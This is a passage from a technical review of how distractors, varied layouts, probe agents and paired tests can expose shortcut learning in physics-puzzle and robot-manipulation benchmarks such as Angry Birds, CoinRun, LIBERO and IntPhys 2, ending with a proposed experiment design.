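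The largest difference between these studies and Angry Birds is that the robot's instruction identifies the target. A policy told to put the apple on the plate has to find the apple and move it there, so a distractor mostly tests whether the policy can find or reach the apple. An Angry Birds agent is told only to destroy the pigs, and the main part of the puzzle is working out which block to hit.

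RoboPRO's results suggest that this help matters. Unfamiliar obstacles had almost no effect while the instruction was clear, but success fell when the researchers described the target indirectly. Li and colleagues take this to mean that the policies depend on the words to locate the target. A physics agent has no such words, so it could be much easier to mislead with a well-chosen distractor.

The robot studies give good reason to expect that training with distractors helps an agent perform when distractors are present. They provide much weaker evidence that such training makes the agent choose objects for the right reason. MESA comes closest to showing this, because its best policy clearly depended on the instruction, but it has no comparison group. The SIR policies show that an agent can do well among distractors while apparently ignoring the object it is supposed to act on.

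Researchers could easily repeat the RoboPRO comparison in Angry Birds. The 2023 generator could save each level with and without its distractors. Researchers would then train one agent on each set and test both agents on both kinds of level. If the agent trained without distractors did well on the plain levels and badly on the others, while the second agent did well on both, the distractors would have changed what the agents learned.

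The cluttered test would also need matched distractors, such as a second reachable round block that doesn't help solve the task when hit, in case the second agent had learned only to shoot the round block.

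## What varied layouts do

Distractors change which objects a level contains. Designers can also change where objects are placed, and most physics benchmarks do this by generating many tasks from each template. The kind of variation matters more than the amount, because layouts can vary widely without breaking the pattern an agent relies on.

Suppose a Rolling level contains a round block that the bird can reach and a second block behind a platform. A designer can vary the level to three degrees.

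| Degree of variation | Example | What the unobstructed-block rule does |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted positions | Every object moves slightly | Picks the right block |
| New arrangement, same solution | The round block starts on a slope above the pig instead of on level ground beside it | Picks the right block |
| Broken pattern | The platform moves, so the bird can reach the second block too | Picks the wrong block half the time |

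Shifting or rearranging the objects gives an agent no reason to drop a shortcut rule, because the rule keeps working as long as the pattern it relies on holds.

Different layout changes defeat different shortcuts. Moving the target far enough will make an agent that repeats a memorized release angle miss, even if the move doesn't affect the unobstructed-block rule. A designer therefore has to consider a particular shortcut when judging whether a layout change is large enough.

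### Agents that ran past the coin

The clearest evidence comes from a platform game rather than a physics puzzle. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, in which an agent starts at the far left of a level, dodges obstacles and earns its only reward by touching a coin. A program generates the levels, so the obstacles differ each time, but the coin is always at the far right.

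Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 of these levels. The agents learned from this variety to get past obstacles in levels they had never seen. But when the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agents generally ignored it and carried on to the right-hand end. Running right had earned the full reward in every training level, so nothing in training favoured looking for the coin.

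The agents might also have been heading for the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. In all 114 runs where an agent reached it, the agent passed through and kept going right.

The pass rate alone would not have revealed this, because it looked like partial success. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It collected 59.13% of the coins, while a simple program that only ran and jumped to the right collected 55.50%. The researchers think the trained agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. In one level, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in plain view behind it.

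Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) made a similar check in *Goal Misgeneralization* by hiding the coin. Their agent earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, so it had mostly been touching coins by accident.

### Breaking the pattern in training

Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, agents were much less likely to run past it, and higher percentages reduced this behavior further.

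Shah and colleagues varied how far the coin could be from the end of the level during training. Spreading it over the rightmost 20% was enough for agents to find coins anywhere, even though they had never seen one in the rest of the level. The training layouts therefore didn't have to cover the test layouts, as long as they made running to the end an unreliable way to get the coin.

Varying a layout slightly doesn't always remove a shortcut. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it learned to go to the corner instead. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner and gradually enlarged that region. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

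One possible explanation is that the mouse learns to go to the corner and then look for cheese, which works wherever the cheese is placed within a small region. A CoinRun agent can learn a similar rule, but it passes most coins as it moves right, so it has a chance to pick them up wherever they are. A mouse heading for the corner may never go near cheese in another part of the maze.

Another maze shows that breaking one pattern can leave a different one intact. In training, the mouse had to reach a diagonal line that appeared in a random place in every maze but was always yellow. When the researchers then offered a red line and a yellow gem, the mouse went for the gem 89% of the time. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the designers cared about colour or shape, since the training mazes fit both goals equally well.

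Armstrong and colleagues offer a remedy that needs no rewards in the new levels. Their agent used ACE, a proprietary algorithm, to study 50 levels with moved coins and propose two possible goals. A person chose "get the coin" over "go right", and after further practice the agent collected 71.70% of the coins. The researchers are promoting their own method, and it still depends on varied layouts because the agent needed levels where the two goals differed.

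### What a broken pattern costs the rule

A simple calculation shows how much pressure such levels put on a shortcut. Suppose a share *s* of the training levels separates the rule from the goal, and the rule happens to pass a fraction *p* of those levels anyway. An agent that has learned the intended solution passes every level. The rule passes all the ordinary levels and some of the others, for a total of

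(1 − *s*) + *sp* = 1 − *s*(1 − *p*).

The rule therefore lowers the agent's average reward by *s*(1 − *p*). If *s* is 2% and *p* is 55.5%, the rate at which Armstrong and colleagues' simple program collected coins, the reduction is 0.9 percentage points. That would be easy to miss on a training curve, but a share of 2% was enough to substantially change how Langosco and colleagues' agents behaved.

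For the unobstructed-block rule in Angry Birds, *p* is the 1/(1 + *k*) worked out earlier, which gives these costs.

| Share of levels with reachable distractors | One distractor in each | Four distractors in each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 points | 0.8 points |
| 10% | 5 points | 8 points |
| 50% | 25 points | 40 points |
| 100% | 50 points | 80 points |

Going from one distractor to four raises the penalty for using the shortcut by 60%, while doubling the share of levels that have a distractor doubles the penalty. If distractors often land out of reach, designers should therefore put at least one within reach in more levels before adding more to levels that already have one within reach.

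The formula also applies to test scores. If 10% of the test levels break the pattern and the rule passes half of those and all the others, it still scores 95%. A designer who reports only the overall pass rate would hardly notice the failures.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a related result about training. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and training stops at some agent whose average reward is within ε of the best possible. If the share of levels that separate the wrong goal from the right one is no larger than ε, an agent that pursues the wrong goal can qualify. This holds even in the worst case, where that agent earns nothing on those levels. If it passes a fraction *p* of them, the same reasoning gives a higher limit of ε/(1 − *p*). For example, with ε at 2% and *p* at one half, the agent could still qualify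 when up to 4% of levels separate the two goals.

The theorem shows only that a shortcut can survive. Which goal an agent learns also depends on how easy each one is to learn. In experiments with three maze games, Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of separating levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten. When cheese usually lay in a corner, the mouse learned to seek the cheese only once about 10% of the levels had it elsewhere. When the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1% was enough. A game in which agents could learn to hoard keys instead of opening chests needed about 10%. So no single share will be safe for every benchmark.

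### What a new template changes

A cross-template test changes many things at once, so its results are harder to interpret than those of a test that moves only a coin. The usual example is PHYRE's standard learning agent from 2019. Bakhtin and colleagues report the agent's overall score, which gives more weight to early successes, and the share of tasks it solved within ten attempts.

| Tier and measure | Within templates | Across templates |
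|---|---|---|
| One ball, score | 77.6 | 36.8 |
| One ball, solved within ten attempts | 81.4% | 34.5% |
| Two balls, score | 67.8 | 23.2 |
| Two balls, solved within ten attempts | 74.9% | 22.4% |

Later methods narrowed this gap but didn't close it. Part of the gap may come from test templates that require physics not covered in the training set.

The spread of the scores fits this explanation. Across ten splits of the tasks, the one-ball score had a standard deviation of 1.1 points within templates and 9.7 across them, so it depended heavily on which templates the researchers held out. Some held-out templates may have been easier than others, or closer to the training set.

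A version of the agent that kept learning from its attempts at the test tasks scored 56.2 across templates, compared with the original agent's 36.8. It had up to 100 attempts at each task, and what it learned on one task could help with later ones from the same template. Much of the original gap therefore seems to come from a lack of practice, though the practice could have taught the agent either physics it lacked or a new shortcut.

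A shortcut can also keep working on a new template. PHYRE's memory agent used one fixed list of actions and still beat random play on unseen templates. Phy-Q's new templates keep the same physical rule but change the size, position and type of several objects at once, so the agents' lower scores on them don't show which pattern the agents had relied on.

### Moving objects in robot tests

LIBERO, a widely used benchmark for robot policies that follow instructions, tests policies on their training tasks with the objects moved so slightly that people can barely see the difference. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested three policies that had scored above 90% on LIBERO. When objects changed places, two of the policies, OpenVLA and π0, solved none of the tasks. The stronger π0.5 solved 38% of the tasks in one group and a smaller share in the others.

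Zhou and colleagues also looked at what the policies did when they failed. When told to pick up a bottle of salad dressing, a policy reached for a can of soup that stood in the bottle's usual place. When the bottle was gone, it closed its gripper on empty air there. It made nearly the same movement when the instruction was a string of random letters. These cases are better evidence of a shortcut than the low scores, because a policy failing at random would be unlikely to keep returning to the old spot.

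Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, tested how far an object has to move before the shortcut fails. They moved the target object by measured distances along two directions of the tabletop, with 200 attempts at each distance and direction. They compared π0.5, trained on LIBERO's original demonstrations, with RageVLA, their own much smaller policy, trained on demonstrations with randomized layouts. Where the two directions gave different results, the table shows both.

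| Change to the scene | π0.5 | RageVLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 96.5% |
| Target moved 7 cm | 91% and 92% | 98% and 99.5% |
| Target moved 14 cm | 59.5% and 61% | 88% and 94% |
| Target moved 21 cm | 39.5% and 18.5% | 90.5% and 83.5% |
| Target moved 28 cm | 10.5% and 7% | 86.5% and 49.5% |
| Objects swapped places | 19.5% | 96.5% |

π0.5 looks like the better policy in the original layout. The two policies perform almost the same after a 7 cm shift but very differently after a 28 cm shift. A designer who tests generalization only with small shifts could easily conclude that both policies have learned to find the object.

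The gradual decline also suggests that π0.5 wasn't just replaying one movement. A policy that replayed one movement would probably fail once the object was out of the gripper's usual path, but π0.5 still succeeded in most attempts at 14 cm. It seems to have been able to adjust its movements near the familiar position but not to search the whole table.

Larger shifts can make tasks impossible. At 35 cm, this happened in half the attempts, because the object was out of reach, the basket was off the table or the file wouldn't load. Unless researchers check that each task can be solved, they could mistake a broken task for evidence of a shortcut.

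A program generated training data for RageVLA by cutting the original demonstrations into phases, such as approaching or grasping an object. It moved and rotated the objects and adjusted each movement to fit the new positions. It then replayed the result in the simulator and kept it only if the task succeeded. In about 70% of the attempts, the program could place objects almost anywhere within reach. It produced more than 130,000 successful demonstrations, and the strategy of going to an object's usual place failed in nearly all of them.

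RageVLA learned to use the objects' positions. When Singh and Kanjilal gave it the wrong position for each object but left the camera images unchanged, its success in the original layouts fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. But they had changed the model's input as well as the layouts. RageVLA receives an explicit list of objects and positions, which π0.5 does not, so the results can't show how much of the gain came from the varied layouts.

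RageVLA's training didn't vary colours or textures, and the model was weakest when those changed. On LIBERO's longest tasks, it succeeded 45% of the time when objects looked different, while π0.5 succeeded 92% of the time. Some of that difference may come from π0.5's much broader earlier training. But RageVLA's weakness is also what we would expect if randomizing positions removes shortcuts based on position and leaves those based on appearance.

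Singh and Kanjilal cite ASPIRE, a different kind of system that handles moved objects well without training on varied demonstrations. In ASPIRE, a language model writes a control program for each task and debugs it on practice layouts. With its strongest language model, ASPIRE came close to full success on LIBERO-PRO's position and task changes, though under a somewhat different test procedure. A program that looks up an object's position before reaching for it doesn't rely on a memorized position.

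### Variation that follows the task

Adding variety can create a shortcut if the variety correlates with the task. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings from many laboratories. Each laboratory's recordings look similar to one another and different from other laboratories' recordings, so a policy can recognize the laboratory from the picture and guess the task from that. When three policies trained on the collection were told to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene, all three tried to pick up a can of Coke, a task from a different laboratory's recordings.

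Xing and colleagues measure the link between an irrelevant factor, such as the camera's viewpoint, and a relevant one, such as the object's position. The measure is 0 if one factor gives no information about the other and 1 if each fully determines the other. For two equally large datasets with no viewpoints or positions in common, it equals

4 / (*C* + 4),

where *C* adds up the variety of viewpoints and positions within each dataset, measured in bits. One option counts as 0 bits, and four equally common options count as 2 bits. If each dataset has one viewpoint and one position, *C* is 0 and the link is 1. If each has four viewpoints and four positions, *C* is 8 and the link falls to one third.

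The shortcut remains despite that drop. Even with four viewpoints in each dataset, every viewpoint identifies which dataset a picture came from and so rules out half the positions. The rule "from this viewpoint, reach for one of these four places" never fails in training. The two datasets have to overlap to break it.

Variety can still help, as simulation experiments by Xing and colleagues show. They trained policies on two datasets, each with its own range of viewpoints and its own object positions, then tested them with the viewpoints from one dataset and the object positions from the other. Policies that had relied entirely on viewpoint and never succeeded began to succeed when the researchers widened the range of viewpoints within each dataset or moved the two ranges closer together.

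More variety can make a shortcut harder to learn than the intended solution, even if the shortcut would still work on every training task. Removing a shortcut therefore may not require breaking the pattern it relies on. But the effect depends on the learner. More object positions helped the policies that received instructions but did not help one that received only images.

Adding viewpoints made matters worse when each task got its own. When the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 in this way, one policy's success dropped to zero when the pairings of tasks and viewpoints were swapped. A level generator could create the same problem by giving each Angry Birds scenario its own style of platform.

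In a test on a real robot arm, adding one object to the training data was enough to break such a link. Xing and colleagues first trained the π0 policy on one object seen from one camera and another object seen from a second camera. When they swapped the cameras, the policy often went for the wrong object and succeeded only 20% of the time. They then added recordings of a third object from both cameras. Success rose to 75%, and the policy stopped choosing objects by camera, even though they hadn't recorded either original object from the other camera.

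Generating artificial pictures of each original scene from the other camera's viewpoint also helped, though less, raising success to 55%.

### Very many random levels

A designer can try to break every pattern at once by generating levels without an intended solution. *Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) introduces a two-dimensional physics world that takes this approach. A program joins random circles and polygons with motors, joints and thrusters. The goal is always to make the green shape touch the blue one without touching a red one. The program discards levels that an agent would solve by doing nothing.

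Matthews and colleagues trained agents on tens of millions of such levels and tested them on 74 levels that people had designed. The agents solved most of the small levels without practicing on them. They solved fewer of the medium-sized levels and improved only slowly on the large ones, possibly because more of the large random levels were impossible and the agents could learn nothing from them.

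The Kinetix levels have no target block for a shared pattern to mark, but they do share other patterns. Moving the green shape straight towards the blue one must often be a good start, and the agents earned a small extra reward for doing so. In one handmade level, however, a car has to back away from the goal to gain enough speed to jump a gap. An agent trained on random levels solved it about 5% of the time, while an agent trained only on that level never solved it in a billion steps. So the random levels had taught the agent something beyond moving towards the goal.

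The researchers didn't look for any particular shortcut, so the results are evidence of broad skill more than of correct reasons.

Adding more levels from the same generator can't break a pattern that all the generator's levels share. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) varies the number of Kinetix training levels from 1 to 65,536 in one experiment. A larger pool makes it harder for an agent to memorize individual levels. But CoinRun's agents had far too many levels to memorize, and they still ran past the coin.

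Most random levels are too easy or impossible, so Matthews and colleagues measured the agent's success rate *q* on each candidate level and preferred to train on those with a high *q*(1 − *q*). This value peaks when the agent succeeds half the time and is zero when it always or never succeeds.

This method would favour a Rolling level with one reachable distractor if the agent picks a block at random, because the agent would succeed about half the time. If the agent always picks the distractor, it never succeeds, and the method would treat the level as if it were impossible.

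### Choosing levels that expose errors

Regret distinguishes impossible levels from solvable ones that the agent fails. It is the best average reward that any agent could earn on a level minus what this agent earns. Regret is zero on an impossible level, since no agent could do better, and at its maximum on a solvable level that the agent always fails.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues used regret to find levels that break a pattern, without specifying the pattern in advance. While the agent trains, a second program samples levels, estimates the regret of each and stores the highest-regret levels for more practice. If the mouse always runs to the corner, levels with cheese elsewhere have high regret and gradually fill the store. Once the mouse learns to go to the cheese wherever it is, those levels lose priority.

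This would provably work under ideal conditions. If an agent's worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest possible, its average reward is within ε of the best possible on any mixture of the available levels, including one made up entirely of levels that break the pattern.

In practice, training usually needed fewer pattern-breaking levels when levels were chosen by regret. In the game with cheese in the corner, every version of the method worked when 1% of the levels broke the pattern, while random sampling needed about 10%. The best version also made small edits to its stored levels and used the highest possible reward for each one. It was robust in all three games, even when only one level in 100,000 broke the pattern.

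Results were worse when the program had to estimate the highest possible reward from the best the agent had achieved so far. In the game with keys and chests, agents seldom did well by luck on the levels that mattered, so the program underestimated the regret on those levels, and the version that edited levels did worse than random sampling. Matthews and colleagues also tried two regret-based methods in Kinetix and found no improvement over random levels.

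The 2023 Angry Birds generator would avoid this difficulty. Its final check finds a winning shot for every level, so the best possible pass rate is 100% and an agent's regret equals its failure rate. A training program could collect the levels an agent keeps failing. If the agent follows the unobstructed-block rule, many of these should contain distractors within reach. Others would probably need a very precise shot, and practice on those would teach the agent to aim.

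If none of the training levels the generator produces breaks the pattern, the rule has zero regret on all of them, and no method of selecting levels will expose it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoided this problem only by letting the program's edits move the cheese out of the corner. A generator for Rolling levels would similarly need an edit that adds a matched distractor, such as a second reachable round block.

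## How to check whether a shortcut remains

Before running any learning agent on the benchmark, a designer who has added distractors and varied the layouts can test whether a shortcut still works. The simplest way is to write an agent that can't reason about physics and count how many tasks it passes.

### Probe agents

τ-bench tests whether AI agents can handle requests from customers of an airline or a shop. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent that used OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 35%.

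Some customers in τ-bench ask for things that the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. The benchmark counts such a task as passed if the database is the same at the end as at the start, so an agent that does nothing always passes. Only 6% of the retail tasks work this way, so the same agent does badly on the retail set as a whole.

This shows that a pass on these tasks is poor evidence that an agent understood the airline's rules, not that GPT-4o passed any of them by doing nothing.

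Doing nothing can't destroy a pig, so Angry Birds needs other probes.

| Probe agent | Information it uses | What its pass rate measures |
|---|---|---|
| Random | None | Luck |
| Scene-blind | Which release angles worked in training | Memorized shots |
| Unobstructed-block | Which blocks the bird can reach | The unobstructed-block rule |
| Round-block | Which reachable blocks are round | A refined version of that rule |

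The unobstructed-block agent would list the blocks, discard those that no shot can reach and choose one of the rest at random. It could then fire every shot that the 2023 generator uses to check a level. Recording both whether any of these shots works and what share of them work would distinguish choosing the right block from aiming well.

If this agent passes 60% of the tasks, a learning agent's score of 60% is not evidence of physical reasoning. But we can't tell from the probe which rule the learning agent follows.

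The probe's score also makes a better zero point than random play. Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Parrots*, rescale scores in this way on a benchmark of questions about computer-generated pictures. If a model's accuracy is *a*, and always giving the same answer to a type of question would score *b*, the adjusted score is

(*a* − *b*) / (1 − *b*).

The adjustment changed one of their results. Each picture came with five questions, and all 16 models scored higher on the fifth than on the fourth. But a constant answer also scored higher on the fifth. For the ten models that the researchers accessed online, it scored 27.5% on the fourth question and 41.4% on the fifth. After the adjustment, only three of those ten models scored higher on the fifth than on the fourth.

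A low score from a probe is evidence only that the rule it follows doesn't work as a shortcut. Xu and colleagues ran only random play as a probe on their pool game, so we can't tell from their results how much of the models' success came from full-power direct shots. A probe can also score low because it aims badly, or high because its rule includes some real physics.

### Training a model on the test set

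Probe agents test only the rules someone has thought of. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, have a model search for patterns instead. They split a benchmark's questions into five parts, train a language model on the text of four parts and test it on the fifth. They repeat this until the model has answered every question without having trained on it. The model never sees the pictures or videos, so any improvement from training comes from patterns in the questions and answers.

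| Benchmark | Score before training | Score after training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (space and objects in videos of rooms) | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench (objects in pictures) | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar (questions chosen because they need the picture) | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| MMMU (questions that need specialist knowledge) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

VSI-Bench and CV-Bench generate questions from templates, the way physics benchmarks generate levels. In VSI-Bench, the answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2". In CV-Bench, 64 of the questions about which object is closer mention books, and books are the right answer to 60 of them.

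A model trained on new data from the same generator learns the same patterns. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 new questions made with VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points when it could see the videos and by 18.8 points when it couldn't. A designer who saw only the first result would probably conclude that the model had become much better at judging space. Training and testing a model on the same templates in a physics benchmark carries the same risk.

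The whole task in a physics benchmark is in the scene, so the designer has to decide which parts of the scene to hide from the model used for the check. One option is to train a simple model to pick out the target block from each block's position, size and support, without showing it the pigs or the surfaces the blocks could roll along. If the model finds the target much more often than chance, the generator has left a pattern that doesn't depend on how the blocks will move.

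Simple models can also show which pattern their answers depend on. Brown and colleagues used a model built from many decision trees. They found that its answers to questions about an object's size depended almost entirely on the average size of that kind of object.

The result also depends on how designers split the tasks. When Brown and colleagues kept all questions about a room in the same part, the tree model's score fell from 43.0 to 38.8, while the language model's gain fell only from 17.9 points to 17.0. An Angry Birds designer could run the test twice, once with each template's levels spread across the parts and once with them kept together. A model that succeeds only in the first run has learned patterns specific to the templates.

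A positive result doesn't mean that an agent will find the pattern, because the model trains on the right answers, while an Angry Birds agent learns only whether its shot worked. Some patterns are also physically relevant, such as the round shape of a block that has to roll.

A negative result can also mislead, since a stronger model might find patterns that this one missed. The test misses any pattern that involves the hidden part of the scene, such as a clear path from the block to the pig. Some shortcuts come from outside the benchmark. On MMMU, GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the pictures, probably from general knowledge, although the smaller model learned almost nothing from training on the test set.

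Deleting the most predictable tasks only partly removes a shortcut. Brown and colleagues removed 54% of VSI-Bench's questions, which lowered the trained video model's score without the videos from 44.7 to 32.0. Its score with the videos also fell, from 57.1 to 48.7, and the researchers didn't repeat the test on the remaining questions. Designers who have a level generator can do better by changing the program and producing new levels.

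### Pairs that reverse the answer

DominoBench's design, in which two nearly identical tasks have different right answers, also works with videos.

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) uses sets of four videos. In one set, a ball rolls down a path with or without a brick on it, and either keeps going straight or changes course. Going straight is possible only if the path is clear, and changing course is possible only if the brick is there. Neither the brick nor the ball's motion is enough to tell whether a video is physically possible, so a model has to combine them.

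*A Shortcut-Aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (Krojer, Komeili and colleagues, 2025) pairs similar videos that have opposite answers to the same question. A model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both videos, so a model that always gives the same answer scores zero.

| Test | People | Best model reported in 2025 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys 2, main set | 96.4% | 57.5% | 50% |
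| IntPhys 2, held-out set | 92.4% | 56.4% | 50% |
| Minimal Video Pairs, both answers right | 92.9% | 40.2% (open models only) | 25% |

The main-set figure slightly overstates the models' performance, because Bordes and colleagues ran most of them about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run. Even so, one model that scored 98.3% on the simpler first version of IntPhys scored only 53.8% on the main set.

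Newer results on IntPhys 2 are still low. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) trained small classifiers on the internal activity of several video models, and they were roughly 55% to 68% accurate on each kind of physical violation. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) got about 58% in a similar test of V-JEPA 2, the best model in the original study. These classifiers learned from labelled videos, so the results show that a model contains some information about the violation, but not that the model uses that information.

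Scoring can also introduce errors. Bordes and colleagues tested models such as V-JEPA 2 by measuring "surprise", the error in a model's predictions of what comes next, which should be larger for the impossible video. But *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) found that the surprise of related models changed in almost the same way over time in both videos, so a little noise could decide which average was higher. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) notes that an average over a whole scene may also pick up differences unrelated to the violation, so it measures surprise only where and when the violation is visible.

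Pair scores look much lower than single-task scores, and the two aren't interchangeable. If a model gets both tasks right in a fraction *P* of the pairs, its single-task accuracy can be anywhere from *P* to (1 + *P*)/2. A pair score of 40.2% is therefore consistent with any single-task accuracy from 40.2% to 70.1%.

Some 2026 models still did no better than guessing when tested on paired scenes. *PhysMind* (2026) used pairs of simulated scenes where the objects start in the same places but a hidden mechanical property changes whether they touch. GPT-5.5 got both scenes right in about 22% of pairs, compared with 23% for random guessing. The paper's own system, also called PhysMind, reached 27%.

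A failed pair doesn't prove that a model used a shortcut, since the models in DominoBench did much better once they were given the calculation. Weaker hints from Ferrara helped little. Pointing to the deciding step raised Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy on the deciding person only from 59% to 65%, and replacing the picture with exact coordinates also had little effect. Still, four Claude models gave identical answers to both pictures in 50% to 69% of pairs, which suggests that they often didn't take the difference between the pictures into account.

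Paired tasks for agents are rarer. Melnik and colleagues report that Virtual Tools, a puzzle game in which the player places an object to start a chain of events, has six pairs of levels. In each pair, one level is a slight modification of the other.

Two paired Angry Birds levels could each have two reachable round blocks on separate surfaces, one of which has a wide gap. The second level would move the gap to the other surface, which changes the right block. An agent that always picks the same block would pass one level and fail the other.

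An agent could still learn to avoid any surface with a gap. A third level could test for this by putting the gap beyond the pig, where it does no harm, and blocking the other surface with a wall. An agent that avoided the gap would then fail the level, whereas the animals in the inverted trap tube lost nothing by avoiding the trap.

Designers can also record which wrong choice each shortcut would lead to. *Diagnosing and Correcting Bias in MLLM for Long Video Understanding* (2026) does this for 320 questions about long videos. Each question has a wrong answer that seems correct based on only the question or a short clip. In Angry Birds, designers could mark the wrong block a shortcut would lead an agent to hit. If the agent hits that block far more often than other wrong blocks, bad aim alone probably doesn't explain its failures.

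### Checking how the agent succeeded

A pass rate in Angry Birds doesn't show how the shot destroyed the pig. The 2023 Angry Birds generator starts from a list of intended events, which a designer can compare with a log of the simulation. DominoBench already records all movements and contacts in every scene.

This comparison finds accidental passes, such as when a bird bounces off a distractor into the pig. It doesn't show whether the agent found an unexpected solution by luck or skill, so designers should examine these cases before counting them as failures.

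The comparison also does not detect use of the unobstructed-block rule. In a Rolling level without distractors, an agent following the rule takes the correct first shot for a wrong reason, and the physics engine then produces the rest of the chain regardless.

Asking an agent for its reasons might help reveal whether it still uses a shortcut. *Grounding Video Reasoning in Physical Signals* (2026) tests whether video models can identify what happened, when and where, because a correct answer alone doesn't show that a model based it on the events in the video. Similarly, an Angry Birds agent could predict, before it shoots, which objects will collide.

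An agent's prediction may be good but have little to do with the action it chooses. Xu and colleagues asked models to predict the effects of their actions in six physics environments. The models sometimes described the result they wanted accurately and then chose controls that couldn't produce it. Changing the scene is a stronger test than asking for a prediction. If an agent says it chose a block because the surface leads to the pig, it should choose differently when the surface is changed so that it no longer leads there.

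### The missing experiment

All these tests look for shortcuts in a finished benchmark or agent. Researchers need to train agents with and without distractors and varied layouts to find out whether these features prevent agents from learning shortcuts.

A full experiment would train agents under six conditions, combining no distractors, random distractors or matched distractors with either fixed or varied layouts. Every Rolling level would use the same arrangement with small shifts in the fixed conditions, while the generator would use many arrangements in the varied ones. All agents would get the same amount of training.

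Researchers would then test every agent on three kinds of level. Plain levels would have no distractors, and out-of-reach levels would have extra blocks that no shot can hit. Matched levels would have the target block and three reachable round blocks that don't solve the task. Each kind would come in familiar and new arrangements.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Agents pass plain and out-of-reach levels but fail matched levels | They learned the unobstructed-block rule or a refinement of it |
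| Agents pass only plain levels | Extra objects confuse them, even those out of reach |
| Agents pass in familiar arrangements but fail in new ones | They learned positions or release angles |
| Agents fail plain levels | They haven't learned the task, so the comparison shows little |

Random distractors are enough if agents trained with them pass the matched levels and agents trained without distractors fail. If only the agents trained with matched distractors pass, random placement isn't enough. Even those agents may have learned a narrower rule, so the test should include wrong blocks that fail for reasons not seen in training.

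The number of test tasks depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. In the matched levels, an agent that picks a reachable block at random and aims well passes 25%. The better Phy-Q learning agents passed about 33% of new tasks from familiar templates, so a useful experiment should be able to tell these two rates apart. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none (5% significance). For pass rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of tasks needed in each condition is about

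*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

| Pass rates to tell apart | Independent tasks per condition |
|---|---|
| 33% and 12% | about 60 |
| 33% and 25% | about 500 |
| 33% and 29% | about 2,100 |

To test whether distractors help more when layouts vary, researchers would need about twice as many tasks per condition to detect an effect of the same size. Testing every agent on the same levels would usually reduce the number of tasks needed.

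The tasks also have to be independent. 500 levels from five templates are not independent, because levels from one template share a solution and an agent tends to pass or fail many of them together. The usual correction multiplies the required number of levels, *n*, by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of levels per template and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. Adding templates therefore helps much more than adding levels to each one. If *ρ* is 0.1, researchers need about 5,500 levels at 100 per template, but only 700 at 5 per template.

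Extra test levels can't compensate for too few training runs. Two agents trained in the same way can learn different rules by chance, so each condition needs several agents, and the analysis has to account for the differences between them.

The experiment can also use environments other than Angry Birds. *KinDER* (Huang, Li and colleagues) provides 25 simulated robot environments that generate new tasks automatically and make it easy to change the number of objects. But existing methods fail in many of these environments, and researchers can't measure the effect of distractors where every agent fails.

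### Models that never trained on the benchmark

This experiment doesn't work for a language model that plays the levels without training on them, because adding distractors to the benchmark can't change what the model has already learned. Its shortcuts come from its earlier training, which may also explain its full-power shots at pool.

Researchers can test the same model on three versions of each level: one with no distractor, one with a reachable square block added, and one with a round block added in the same place, where hitting the round block doesn't solve the level. If the model does worse only when the round block is added, that suggests it chooses blocks by shape. If it does equally badly with either block, the extra object may simply be confusing it. A final version could change the surfaces so that the added round block becomes the right one to hit, and a model that understands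 the level should switch to it.

Each version should go to the model in a fresh conversation, as Ferrara did with every question in DominoBench. Otherwise the model could learn from earlier versions that the added block is usually wrong. Generated levels are also safer than levels from the commercial game, because the model may have read guides to the commercial levels.

A model's developer may have trained it on similar levels without telling the benchmark's designer. The video model trained on questions from VSI-Bench's templates, for example, learned the generator's patterns without seeing any of the test questions. New levels from the same generator wouldn't reveal whether a model relies on such patterns, so the designer would also need levels from a generator that places objects differently.
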